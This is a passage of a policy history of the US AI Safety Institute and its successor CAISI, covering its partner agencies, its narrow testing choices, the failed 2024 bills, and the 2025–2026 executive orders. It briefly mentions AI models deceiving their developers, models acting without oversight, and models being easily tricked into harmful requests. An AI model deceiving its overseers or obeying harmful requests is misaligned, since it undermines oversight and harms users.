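On 20 November 2024 AISI announced a group of agencies called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. They would develop new tests together, assess risks to national security and carry out joint red-teaming. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way to carry out Biden's memorandum. AISI chaired the group, and the first members were

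- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; and
- the National Institutes of Health.

Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. None of these members works mainly on discrimination or consumer protection. AISI could have invited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers to form a similar group, but it did not announce one.

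The partnership affected the tests almost immediately. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency with helping on the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security on the biology tests. The cybersecurity specialists read records of o1's actions and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. A fairness test would have needed similar advice from people who know how employers or hospitals make decisions.

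### The San Francisco meeting

Present harms had a larger place in AISI's international work. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments declared that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Before the resulting network first met, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged the network's members to settle their objectives, deliverables and timelines. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the network was formally launched in San Francisco on 21 November by safety institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission.

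TIME reported three priorities for the meeting: managing the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models, and assessing the risks of advanced AI. Only synthetic content had research funding attached, which NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* puts at more than $11 million.

That figure probably overstates what researchers on synthetic content received. According to SIIA, a software industry association, South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) allocated $3.8 million, which already adds up to $11 million. But ANSI (2024) says the American money was meant to help partner countries develop and use AI safely, "including" research on synthetic content. So only part of it may have gone to that research, and it came from the foreign aid agency, not AISI. Australia's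 national science agency, two foundations and an industry-backed fund also contributed.

Synthetic content was a good subject for international cooperation because it affects individuals, elections and whole societies, and because fake images cross borders easily.

Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes also tried out a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used three public sets of questions, including one that compares performance across fourteen languages. The language comparison was the closest any of AISI's published tests came to measuring whether a model serves some groups worse than others, which NIST had listed under bias in its Generative AI Profile. But NIST explained that the institutes chose the questions mainly to learn how to run tests together and did not expect new findings about the model.

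### Why the tests were narrow

In the two reports, the institutes explained why they tested hacking, biology and AI development, but gave no reason for leaving out discrimination. The national security memorandum cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden signed it after the institutes had tested the upgraded Sonnet. AISI may have known about the memorandum in advance, but it also had older instructions. Biden's 2023 order had emphasised biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the Commerce Department had told Christiano, who was in charge of the tests, to concentrate on national security. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had also said that existing regulators could deal with AI in lending and hiring.

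NIST also said the institutes had limited time and "finite resources". These limits forced them to choose between subjects but do not explain why they chose the ones they did.

Other reasons are plausible but less well documented. AISI's partners could lend it experts on weapons and cyberattacks, who sometimes know things that companies are not allowed to know. A government institute can therefore add more to a company's own tests on these subjects than on bias, where university researchers and companies had already published methods. This is a sensible reason to specialise, but companies also have an interest in how their bias results look, so there is reason for someone independent to check them.

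The joint work with Britain may also have narrowed the choice of what to test. In its summary of the Sonnet test, NIST noted in discussing safeguards that what counts as a harmful request "is often subjective" and differs between the two countries. The same problem would probably be worse for discrimination, because people disagree about when an unequal result is unfair, while almost everyone agrees that a model should not help build a biological weapon. UK AISI describes its model evaluations as covering chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards, so the two institutes already shared these subjects.

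There is little sign that the developers stood in the way. OpenAI published its own bias results, and NIST did not mention any limit on what AISI could test. However, NIST described access to models, not to records of how customers used them. Without those records, AISI would have struggled to study what happened to real job applicants or patients.

This makes bias hard to measure in a general model. Suppose testers try a model in ten settings and find no gap between men and women in nine, but a gap of ten percentage points in hiring. The average gap is one point, which looks minor. If most customers use the model for hiring, the average gap in actual use is closer to ten. The testers cannot know which number is more accurate unless they know how people will use the model.

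Tests of dangerous capabilities have less of this problem, because it is useful to know whether a model can do something at all. For hacking, it makes sense to count a challenge as solved after one success in ten tries, because an attacker can keep trying. For discrimination, testers need to know how often the model treats people unequally and in which decisions. The civil society groups that met AISI in September 2024 had asked for tests of this kind, in the places where people use AI.

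The difficulty explains why AISI had no thorough test of discrimination ready in 2024, but not why it published no test at all. AISI was already using public question sets in biology and hacking while openly describing their flaws, and it could have done the same with BBQ. It probably didn't because bias was not a priority for the people who chose the tests, although no official is on record as saying so.

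## The attempt to put the institute into law

When AISI published its first model tests, Congress had still not passed a law establishing it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had set it up inside NIST using her existing powers, so a later secretary could rename it, change its work or close it. Congress could have made that harder with an authorising law, which creates a body and lists its duties. Instead, Congress passed only appropriations, which provide money, usually for a year at a time.

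After a Senate committee approved a bill to authorise AISI in July 2024, MeriTalk reported that the institute might not survive beyond that year unless Congress acted. MeriTalk also credited Biden's executive order with creating AISI, which was not quite right. Cancelling the order would have removed the instructions behind much of AISI's work, but it would not have automatically closed the institute.

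### What the two bills covered

In April 2024 Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. It eventually had nine sponsors, four of them Republicans. The bill would have created a permanent AI Safety Institute at NIST to assess AI systems, help write voluntary standards and work with allied countries. A separate program would have let companies volunteer their models for testing.

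The first version of the bill covered present harms only modestly. The institute would have studied how to measure privacy, helped agencies track incidents in which AI hurt people, and written guidelines to stop AI systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights". Those other rights could include equal treatment, though the sponsors did not name it. Their definition of red-teaming closely follows the one in Biden's order, but they changed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" to "harmful outputs".

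Cantwell and Young then replaced this text with a shorter one that dropped privacy, other rights and the tracking of incidents. The institute would still have worked on detecting and labelling synthetic content. Its testing program would have had to prioritize security vulnerabilities, including those involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The sponsors thus removed most of their own bill's work on present harms. They may have hoped to win over more Republicans.

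In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* on 9 September with fellow Republican Frank Lucas and Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Ted Lieu. They proposed a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST. This bipartisan group left "safety" out of the name nine months before the Commerce Department dropped it. In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute somewhat prefers the Senate's name, because other countries used similar names for their institutes.

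The House sponsors kept safety among the center's subjects, which were "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". This list roughly matches the first three of the seven traits in NIST's risk framework and leaves out accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The center was to support research on risks "across several timescales", a phrase that resembles Harris's spectrum. Because the biased hospital software described earlier works less well for some patients, the center could also have studied it as a reliability problem, but the bill as introduced did not direct it to.

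| | Senate bill, April 2024 | Senate bill, committee version | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Not named, but guidelines on "other rights" | No task for the institute; limits on what agencies may recommend | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | Research and guidelines | No task | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic content | Guidelines | Tools and guidelines | Not mentioned |
| Security threats | Guidelines on weaknesses in foundation models | Priority for cyberattacks and weapons in the testing program | Study of risks to economic and national security |
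| New enforcement powers | – | None | None |
| Money | – | No sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| End date | – | Seven years for the testing program | Six years for the center |

### Ted Cruz and the July markup

The Senate committee considered its bill on 31 July 2024. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda, including one to replace Cantwell and Young's bill entirely, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). Cruz and other critics of the institute had several complaints, not all about the same part of its work.

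One objection was about regulation. According to MeriTalk, Cruz objected that Biden had told NIST to guide agencies and companies in developing "standards by which to regulate AI". NIST's standards are voluntary, but Cruz had some grounds for concern because the White House had promised in November 2023 that AISI would write guidance for regulators.

Neither bill gave the institute new enforcement power. The House bill went further and barred any federal, state, local or tribal agency from using information a company had given NIST for this work to regulate that company. If the center tested a company's chatbot and found that it suggested lower salaries to women, or that it could help with weapons, a regulator would have needed to discover this some other way. The Future of Life Institute called the rule "highly risky".

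Cruz also objected to the government's work on equity. He complained that NIST's Generative AI Profile, released five days earlier, listed misinformation, environmental damage and the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among AI's risks. The committee rejected several of his attempts to weaken Biden's order but accepted an amendment on this subject.

MeriTalk described the amendment as a statement against guidance that one race or sex is superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The text went much further. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to prohibit any agency policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" 13 ideas, including that

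- AI systems should be designed "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts";
- developers should change input data to prevent such impacts; and
- developers or users should assess disparate impact before they put a system to use.

This was a serious restriction for NIST, which works mainly through recommendations. NIST could perhaps still have measured bias in a model, but it could hardly have advised a hospital to compare how software scored different groups of patients before using that software. The directive would probably also have ended the rule that federal agencies test their own systems for disparities between groups. The bill would have made the safety institute permanent while stopping much of the government's other work on discrimination.

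The newsletter Transformer noted that the amendment targeted many AI ethics provisions. The Future of Life Institute opposed the amendment because it could keep agencies, including AISI, from doing valuable research. Researchers who study present harms had accused the same organisation of ignoring their concerns in its 2023 pause letter.

Cruz had no general objection to laws on present harms. At the same session the committee approved the Take It Down Act, which he had introduced with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Congress therefore passed a binding law on the harm in Harris's example, a woman threatened with explicit deepfakes, while the institute still had none. It did not need to call the problem "AI safety" to do so.

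### The complaint about outside influence

Some critics worried about who was running the institute and whose research it would fund. Cruz called the institute "radical" and said White House political officials and members of big tech companies ran it. His claim had some basis for Kelly, who had come from the White House, and Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI, but not for Tabassi, a NIST scientist.

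House Science Committee leaders Lucas and Lofgren and several colleagues had raised a different concern in their December 2023 letter about NIST's planned research grants. They wrote that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and had not benefited from criticism by outside experts, and that researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to choose grant recipients openly and on scientific merit.

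Lucas and Lofgren did not oppose the institute itself, since they sponsored the House bill nine months later. That bill would have required the center to follow scientific integrity rules and to let staff, companies and the public report violations anonymously. It would also have required the center to support research on "demonstrable" safety risks, a word that fits the letter's concern about evidence.

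Another of Cruz's successful amendments covered fellows, contractors and consultants who work for an agency without being federal employees. Each would have had to certify that they would perform no "inherently governmental functions", and inspectors general would have checked every year who was paying them. Critics of effective altruism worried about private donors paying experts to work on AI policy inside government. The amendment names no movement or donor, but it would have exposed such arrangements. The Future of Life Institute thought it might discourage specialists the testing program would need.

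The Republican platform of July 2024 combined two of these complaints. It promised to repeal Biden's order because the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The sentence contains no objection to testing models for help with weapons and does not mention the institute.

The debate gives some support to the earlier warning that a broad definition of safety would make the whole project easier to attack. Someone who disliked equity guidance could oppose the institute even though it published no tests for discrimination. But the evidence is limited, because the committee approved the bill anyway. The complaints about regulation and outside influence would also have applied to an institute that worked only on catastrophic risk.

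### Why companies supported the institute

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill in the week of the vote. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Scale AI among the House bill's endorsers, along with Carnegie Mellon University and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It also lists Humane Intelligence, which later ran the red-teaming exercise whose results NIST never published. The list includes no traditional civil rights group, although such groups had joined the institute's consortium.

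In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked congressional leaders to authorise the institute before the end of the year. They argued that it would help the United States lead on AI standards while other countries were setting up their own institutes. Cantwell and Young gave similar reasons for their bill: Cantwell stressed voluntary standards and cooperation with industry, and Young spoke of American leadership and democratic values.

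Companies also had their own reasons to like these bills, which offered government expertise on weapons and cyberattacks without requiring them to hand over a model. The Senate version would have barred AISI from sharing material a company marked as confidential with anyone outside the company and AISI. Read literally, this could have prevented AISI from sharing such material with the National Security Agency specialists who helped it test o1. The Future of Life Institute asked for a national security exception.

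### How the bills died

The Senate committee approved its bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so individual senators' votes were not recorded. The House committee approved Obernolte's bill the same way on 11 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. By then the House bill had eight Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*.

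Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber. Time was short, partly because the Senate committee had removed its bill from an earlier session in May. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) suggested that Congress might attach some of the provisions to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Congress did not attach the institute's authorisation.

Cantwell formally reported her bill to the Senate on 18 December. Both bills expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Cruz then became chair of the Commerce Committee. When Trump took office later that month, AISI still depended on the Commerce Secretary.

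It is hard to say whether a narrower bill would have passed. The House bill did not cover discrimination, privacy or synthetic content, and it had support from both parties and the largest AI companies, but it still did not get a floor vote. Lack of time therefore seems a better explanation for the failure than the full-spectrum framing, at least for that bill.

### A small budget

In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on AISI in its first year. The British government had given the taskforce that became the UK institute an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time), spread over more than one year. NIST was also short of money for its older work. That month The Washington Post described leaks, mould and power failures in NIST's buildings.

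| Proposal or decision | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Biden's request for fiscal 2025 | About $50 million | Not granted |
| House bill of 2024, for fiscal 2025 | $10 million | Expired |
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| House bill of 2026, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Approved by committee |
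| Obernolte's amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ 40 specialists for a year and leave nothing for computing. An institute of that size would have struggled to test frontier models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, privacy and fraud, though running a public set of bias questions would have cost little.

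The Senate version would also have let NIST recruit faster by raising the number of technical experts it could hire outside the normal civil service process from 15 to 30. This limit applied only to these special appointments, but the Future of Life Institute treated it as a limit on the AI safety institute's whole staff and called it extremely restrictive.

### New bills in 2026

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and legislators wrote later bills around the new body. Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026. It would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

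Obernolte introduced a new House bill on 18 June 2026 that would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's official title, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026), refers only to evaluating AI systems, whereas the 2024 title described evaluating their "robustness, resilience, and safety".

The House Science Committee approved the measure unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thought $20 million a year was "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, but he withdrew his proposal for $100 million because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on special technical appointments. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger budget and promised to work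 on the figure.

The committee addressed some other AI problems in separate bills that day. One would direct NIST to support research and standards for determining where digital content comes from, which could help victims of deepfakes. Another would create a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems.

Obernolte was also working on a broader proposal with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would combine a legal basis for CAISI with rules on frontier model safety and monitoring of AI's effects on workers. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would also override state AI laws for three years. Depending on which state laws it overrode, the proposal could give the center a permanent legal basis while suspending state protections against present harms.

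As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed any of these proposals. Congress has funded the successor body, but there is still no dedicated law setting its duties.

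## The revocation of 2025 and the institute's successors

Congress had not written Biden's Executive Order 14110 or AISI into law, so the new administration could change both without a vote. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Commerce Department renamed AISI in June and kept most of its security work, but dropped individual rights from its remit.

### The two January orders

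Trump revoked Biden's order in Executive Order 14148, which listed 78 orders and memoranda for revocation. He accused the previous administration of embedding "radical" practices across the government, but gave no reason specific to AI. The revocation ended frontier developers' duty to report their training plans and red-team results. It also left the Commerce Department's proposed rule on quarterly reports without the order it was meant to carry out. NIST's voluntary guidance and AISI remained in place.

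Trump gave his reasons three days later, in Executive Order 14179. He wrote that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that some existing policies were barriers to innovation (Federal Register, 2025). He made it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He did not define "ideological bias" or mention AISI.

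Three White House advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind anything that might obstruct the new policy. Until they finished, they had to grant every exemption the old rules allowed. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days and told OMB to revise its rules on the government's use of AI, which OMB did in memorandum M-25-21.

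The review made guidance on present harms harder to defend than guidance on frontier risks. An official could easily defend guidance on biological weapons because national security was one of the policy's three aims, while guidance on discrimination had no such obvious justification. Someone could still have argued that software which misjudges patients is a poor product and bad for competitiveness, but Trump had told the reviewers to look for obstacles to American dominance, not for harms that the revocation left uncovered.

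### Paris and the cuts at NIST

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, announced her departure on 5 February and later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI had tested. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of the same series as the Bletchley Park meeting. Reuters had reported that the American delegation would include no one from AISI.

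Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, but that "focus matters". He thought excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, since they may protect it from competitors. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had doubted licences for similar reasons in 2023, though she wanted companies to face more liability, while Vance wanted fewer rules.

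Fifteen months earlier, Harris had used the first summit to argue that safety should cover more. Vance treated the word as a name for excessive caution, which he wanted governments to give up, and did not argue about what it covered. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the 2025 summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

On 19 February Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are generally in their first year or two in a post and have fewer protections. AISI had been hiring for only about a year, so a cut on that scale could have removed much of its staff. In early March NIST dismissed far fewer people, about 70 across the whole agency, and it is unclear how many of them worked at AISI. The institute also lost senior people who were not dismissed. Kelly left, and Elham Tabassi, the institute's chief technology officer,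 later moved to the Brookings Institution.

### Britain changes "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023, British officials had said the institute was exploring everything from bias to loss of control over AI.

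The new remit still covered some present harms. Kyle gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on criminal misuse, including fraud and sexual-abuse images, which already have many victims. The British government was separating deliberate harm from unintended harm, much as AISI had done in its misuse guide of July 2024. Under this division, security problems include a criminal cloning someone's voice to empty a bank account, but not a bank's software unfairly refusing loans.

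Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That was roughly true of its published model tests, since neither of its joint tests with AISI in 2024 had measured discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that had attended AISI's listening session in Princeton, was still deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Once ministers have ruled a subject out, it is much harder for an institute to start studying it later.

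Kyle belonged to a Labour government, so the narrowing in both countries is hard to explain entirely by conservative dislike of equity policies. He may have wanted to stay close to Washington, and the timing fits, but there is no direct evidence of this. Britain had also complained that the Paris declaration did not deal well enough with national security, so the government may simply have thought national security was the work a state institute could do best.

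### The rewritten consortium agreement

In early March 2025, NIST sent members of AISI's consortium a new version of the research contract they had signed. WIRED reported the changes that month in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

| Subject | Original agreement | Version of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills expected of members | Included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | All three terms removed |
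| Bias | Encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behaviour in models | Asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias" |
| Synthetic content | Tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling it | Removed |
| Purpose | Trustworthy AI | "Human flourishing and economic competitiveness" |

The last phrase comes almost unchanged from Trump's January order. WIRED also reported that NIST asked one working group to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

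Some later accounts made the change sound broader than it was. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, whereas WIRED reported that NIST had removed the terms from the skills it expected. The contract applied only to work with the consortium, so a member university could still study fairness with its own money. The consortium had never controlled which models AISI tested.

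Members who wanted to work on discrimination had lost the part of the contract that supported them, and so had those who studied deepfakes, even though synthetic content had been part of AISI's work from the start. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group in the consortium, told WIRED that she was not surprised. She thought the institute had probably needed to rewrite its plan to survive.

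### Two meanings of "bias"

The administration's complaint about ideology had a real example behind it. In February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini model for pictures of America's founders or of German soldiers in 1943, it drew some of them as Black or Asian. Google paused the feature and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The tuning was meant to correct the lack of variety in generated images, a bias that NIST described later that year in its Generative AI Profile, but it made the model produce false pictures. Vance mentioned this kind of error in Paris.

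In July 2025 Trump turned the complaint into a purchasing rule, ordering agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, in an order against state AI laws, he wrote that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results, because developers would have to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

Critics replied that researchers can measure bias. In a Tech Policy Press article on the rewritten agreement, Smith (2025) called the change short-sighted and argued that work on AI bias is science rather than ideology.

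The biased hospital software described earlier helps show where each side is right. Suppose 200 patients in each of two groups badly need extra care. The software finds 160 of them in the first group but only 100 in the second, because the old records understate how sick the second group is. If a developer adds better medical data and the software then finds 160 in both groups, it becomes both less biased and more accurate, so Trump's objection does not apply here.

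Now suppose that 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second need extra care, and that the software finds 80 percent of them in each group, or 160 and 80. Under a rule requiring equal numbers, the hospital would have to either pass over another 80 sick people in the first group or select 80 more people in the second, at least 60 of them healthy. The objection is sound in this case. In the Profile's terms, this harmful rule imposed demographic parity, whereas the useful correction brought the software closer to equal opportunity.

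Researchers needed to know which kind of work "reducing ideological bias" ruled out. They could not tell from Trump's January order, and the terms NIST removed covered both kinds. A cautious scientist might have avoided the whole subject, including corrections that would have made a system more accurate.

The complaint about ideology also does little to explain why NIST dropped work on content provenance. A watermark can show that a picture came from an image generator regardless of its political content. Conservatives also worried that officials who fight "misinformation" end up deciding what people may say. That concern is reasonable for software that judges whether a claim is true, but much less so for a record of which program made an image. The administration did act to help victims of deepfakes when Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, but investigators still need technical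 ways to show that an image is fake.

### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

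This was a poor description of AISI, which could not regulate anyone and had published no test of what models say about politics. It fits Biden's order somewhat better, which used a defence law to make frontier developers report to the government. Lutnick may also have meant that voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice if regulators or large customers adopt it, as Kelly had hoped customers would. But the revocation had already ended the reporting duty, so by June Lutnick had few restrictions left to remove.

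The department's list of CAISI's duties shows what Lutnick kept and what he changed.

| Function | AISI | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | The government's main contact for voluntary safety tests | Industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research |
| Agreements | Voluntary, with developers | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, models acting alone, and automated AI development | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
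| Individual rights | Part of its mission, with tests "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic content | One of Kelly's three main subjects | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI | No separate task in its strategic vision | Assess rivals' systems, how widely people adopt them, and any backdoors or foreign influence |
| Government partners | Defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies | Defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and the White House science office |
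| International work | A network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards |

Much of the left-hand column comes from Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. Lutnick kept the memorandum's arrangements for company contact, voluntary agreements and unclassified tests, in similar words. CAISI therefore continued the part of AISI's work that had produced its published model tests. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the announcement on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had supported the 2024 House bill. In his view, the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties.

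That reading is fair if the core mission was to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It is less fair if the core mission was the one AISI had published, which covered "the spectrum of risks" and named individual rights. In June 2025, people who had hoped AISI would eventually carry out that part of its mission lost their basis for arguing that it should.

Lutnick also narrowed the coverage of frontier risk. His examples do not include loss of human control, which Biden had named in 2023 and which AISI had begun to approach by testing whether models could do AI research, though the words "such as" left room for it. But the word "demonstrable", which House members had also used in their 2024 bill, suits risks that testers can show today better than risks that depend on future systems. The department listed "covert, malicious behavior" by AI as a concern, but only in systems made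 by adversaries. An American model that deceived its developers would have to be covered under national security in general.

The most important addition was competition. Measuring how many countries have adopted a Chinese model is market research, unlike testing it for backdoors, which protects its users. In March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its five focus areas to NIST's advisory committee. The first was to spread AI through the American economy, according to slides from NIST (2026). Three others were to encourage foreign countries to adopt American AI, to track competition with China and to protect American systems from adversaries. Only the remaining one, the secure deployment of American AI, closely resembled AISI's original purpose.

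### The Action Plan and the risk framework

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It instructed NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Read literally, the plan's instruction would change little in the main framework. NIST would have to remove a passage advising organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when choosing who works on AI risk. But the plan did not tell NIST to remove "fair, with harmful bias managed", one of the framework's seven traits of trustworthy AI. The instruction could affect more of the Generative AI Profile, which treats misinformation as part of a major risk and lists environmental damage. NIST could still remove more than the instruction requires, since "equity" can mean anything from hiring policy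 to equal error rates.

NIST seems to have been in no hurry to revise the framework. Its list of AI news through November 2026 includes many other guides and drafts, but no revised framework. The January 2023 edition therefore, oddly, still stands. Companies have used it for years, so changing it affects more people than changing a consortium contract.

The plan covered other kinds of risk more broadly than its critics sometimes acknowledged. It called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, which Lutnick had not included in his list of duties. It directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it asked NIST to consider turning its work on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline for courts. Present harms thus remained on NIST's agenda where they affected criminal evidence, but the plan did not ask NIST to measure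 discrimination.

It also asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. That autumn, CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that they repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models did and were much easier to trick into obeying harmful requests.

This evaluation tested for a present harm, though it was not labelled as one. It concerned false information reaching ordinary users, and the testers had to decide which statements were misleading, a kind of judgement that critics of misinformation research thought governments should not make. The administration would answer that CAISI punished nobody for their opinions and that a foreign state's propaganda differs from the opinions of Americans, which is true. But the evaluation showed that CAISI could test models' answers on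 contested subjects when officials wanted it to, which weakens any claim that such tests are too subjective for a standards agency.

### The consortium returns

In May 2026 the consortium became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of Trump's new approach to AI. To explain the change, NIST cited Trump's January 2025 order, the Action Plan, its own strategy for moving new technologies from development to adoption, and the 2020 Act of Congress behind its work on AI. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign a contract amendment.

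The consortium's task groups include one on chemical and biological security and another called "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" (ANSI, 2026). Bias had therefore returned to the consortium's work a little over a year after NIST removed fairness from the skills it expected.

The group may do less than its name suggests. An earlier program with the same title, run by the intelligence agencies' research arm, dealt with flaws in language models that could mislead analysts who use them, including invented facts. "Bias" in that sense covers any systematic distortion. It would include both wrong summaries of a foreign newspaper and worse salary advice for women, but researchers could spend all their time on the first kind of error. Other groups work on evaluation methods and on standard documents describing AI systems, which auditors of ordinary software could also use.

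### Who tests frontier models in 2026

Trump returned to the testing of frontier models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out requiring a licence or permit to release a model.

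| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that pose serious risks, with computing power as the first test | Those above a threshold of skill at cyberattacks |
| Who sets or applies the test | The Commerce Secretary | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Can companies see the threshold? | Yes, 10^26 operations | The tests are classified, though the government may share assessments |
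| What companies do | Report, as a legal duty | Offer access, if they choose |
| Subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |

The new threshold tests hacking ability, which is closer to the threat than the old measure, computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. But the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Nor would it cover loss of control, unless that took the form of a cyberattack.

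The order does not mention CAISI. Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, and told them to consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST. In 2024 AISI had chaired the government's task force on such tests, with the NSA as a member. CAISI could still lead unclassified evaluations, and its staff may contribute through NIST, but another agency now decides which models' hacking abilities count as the most dangerous.

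One section of the order deals with crime that already has victims. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, but only against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it while doing so. This covers a thief who uses AI to hack a bank, but not one who clones a grandson's voice and phones the grandmother for money, because that thief has not broken into a computer. Ordinary fraud law still applies to him.

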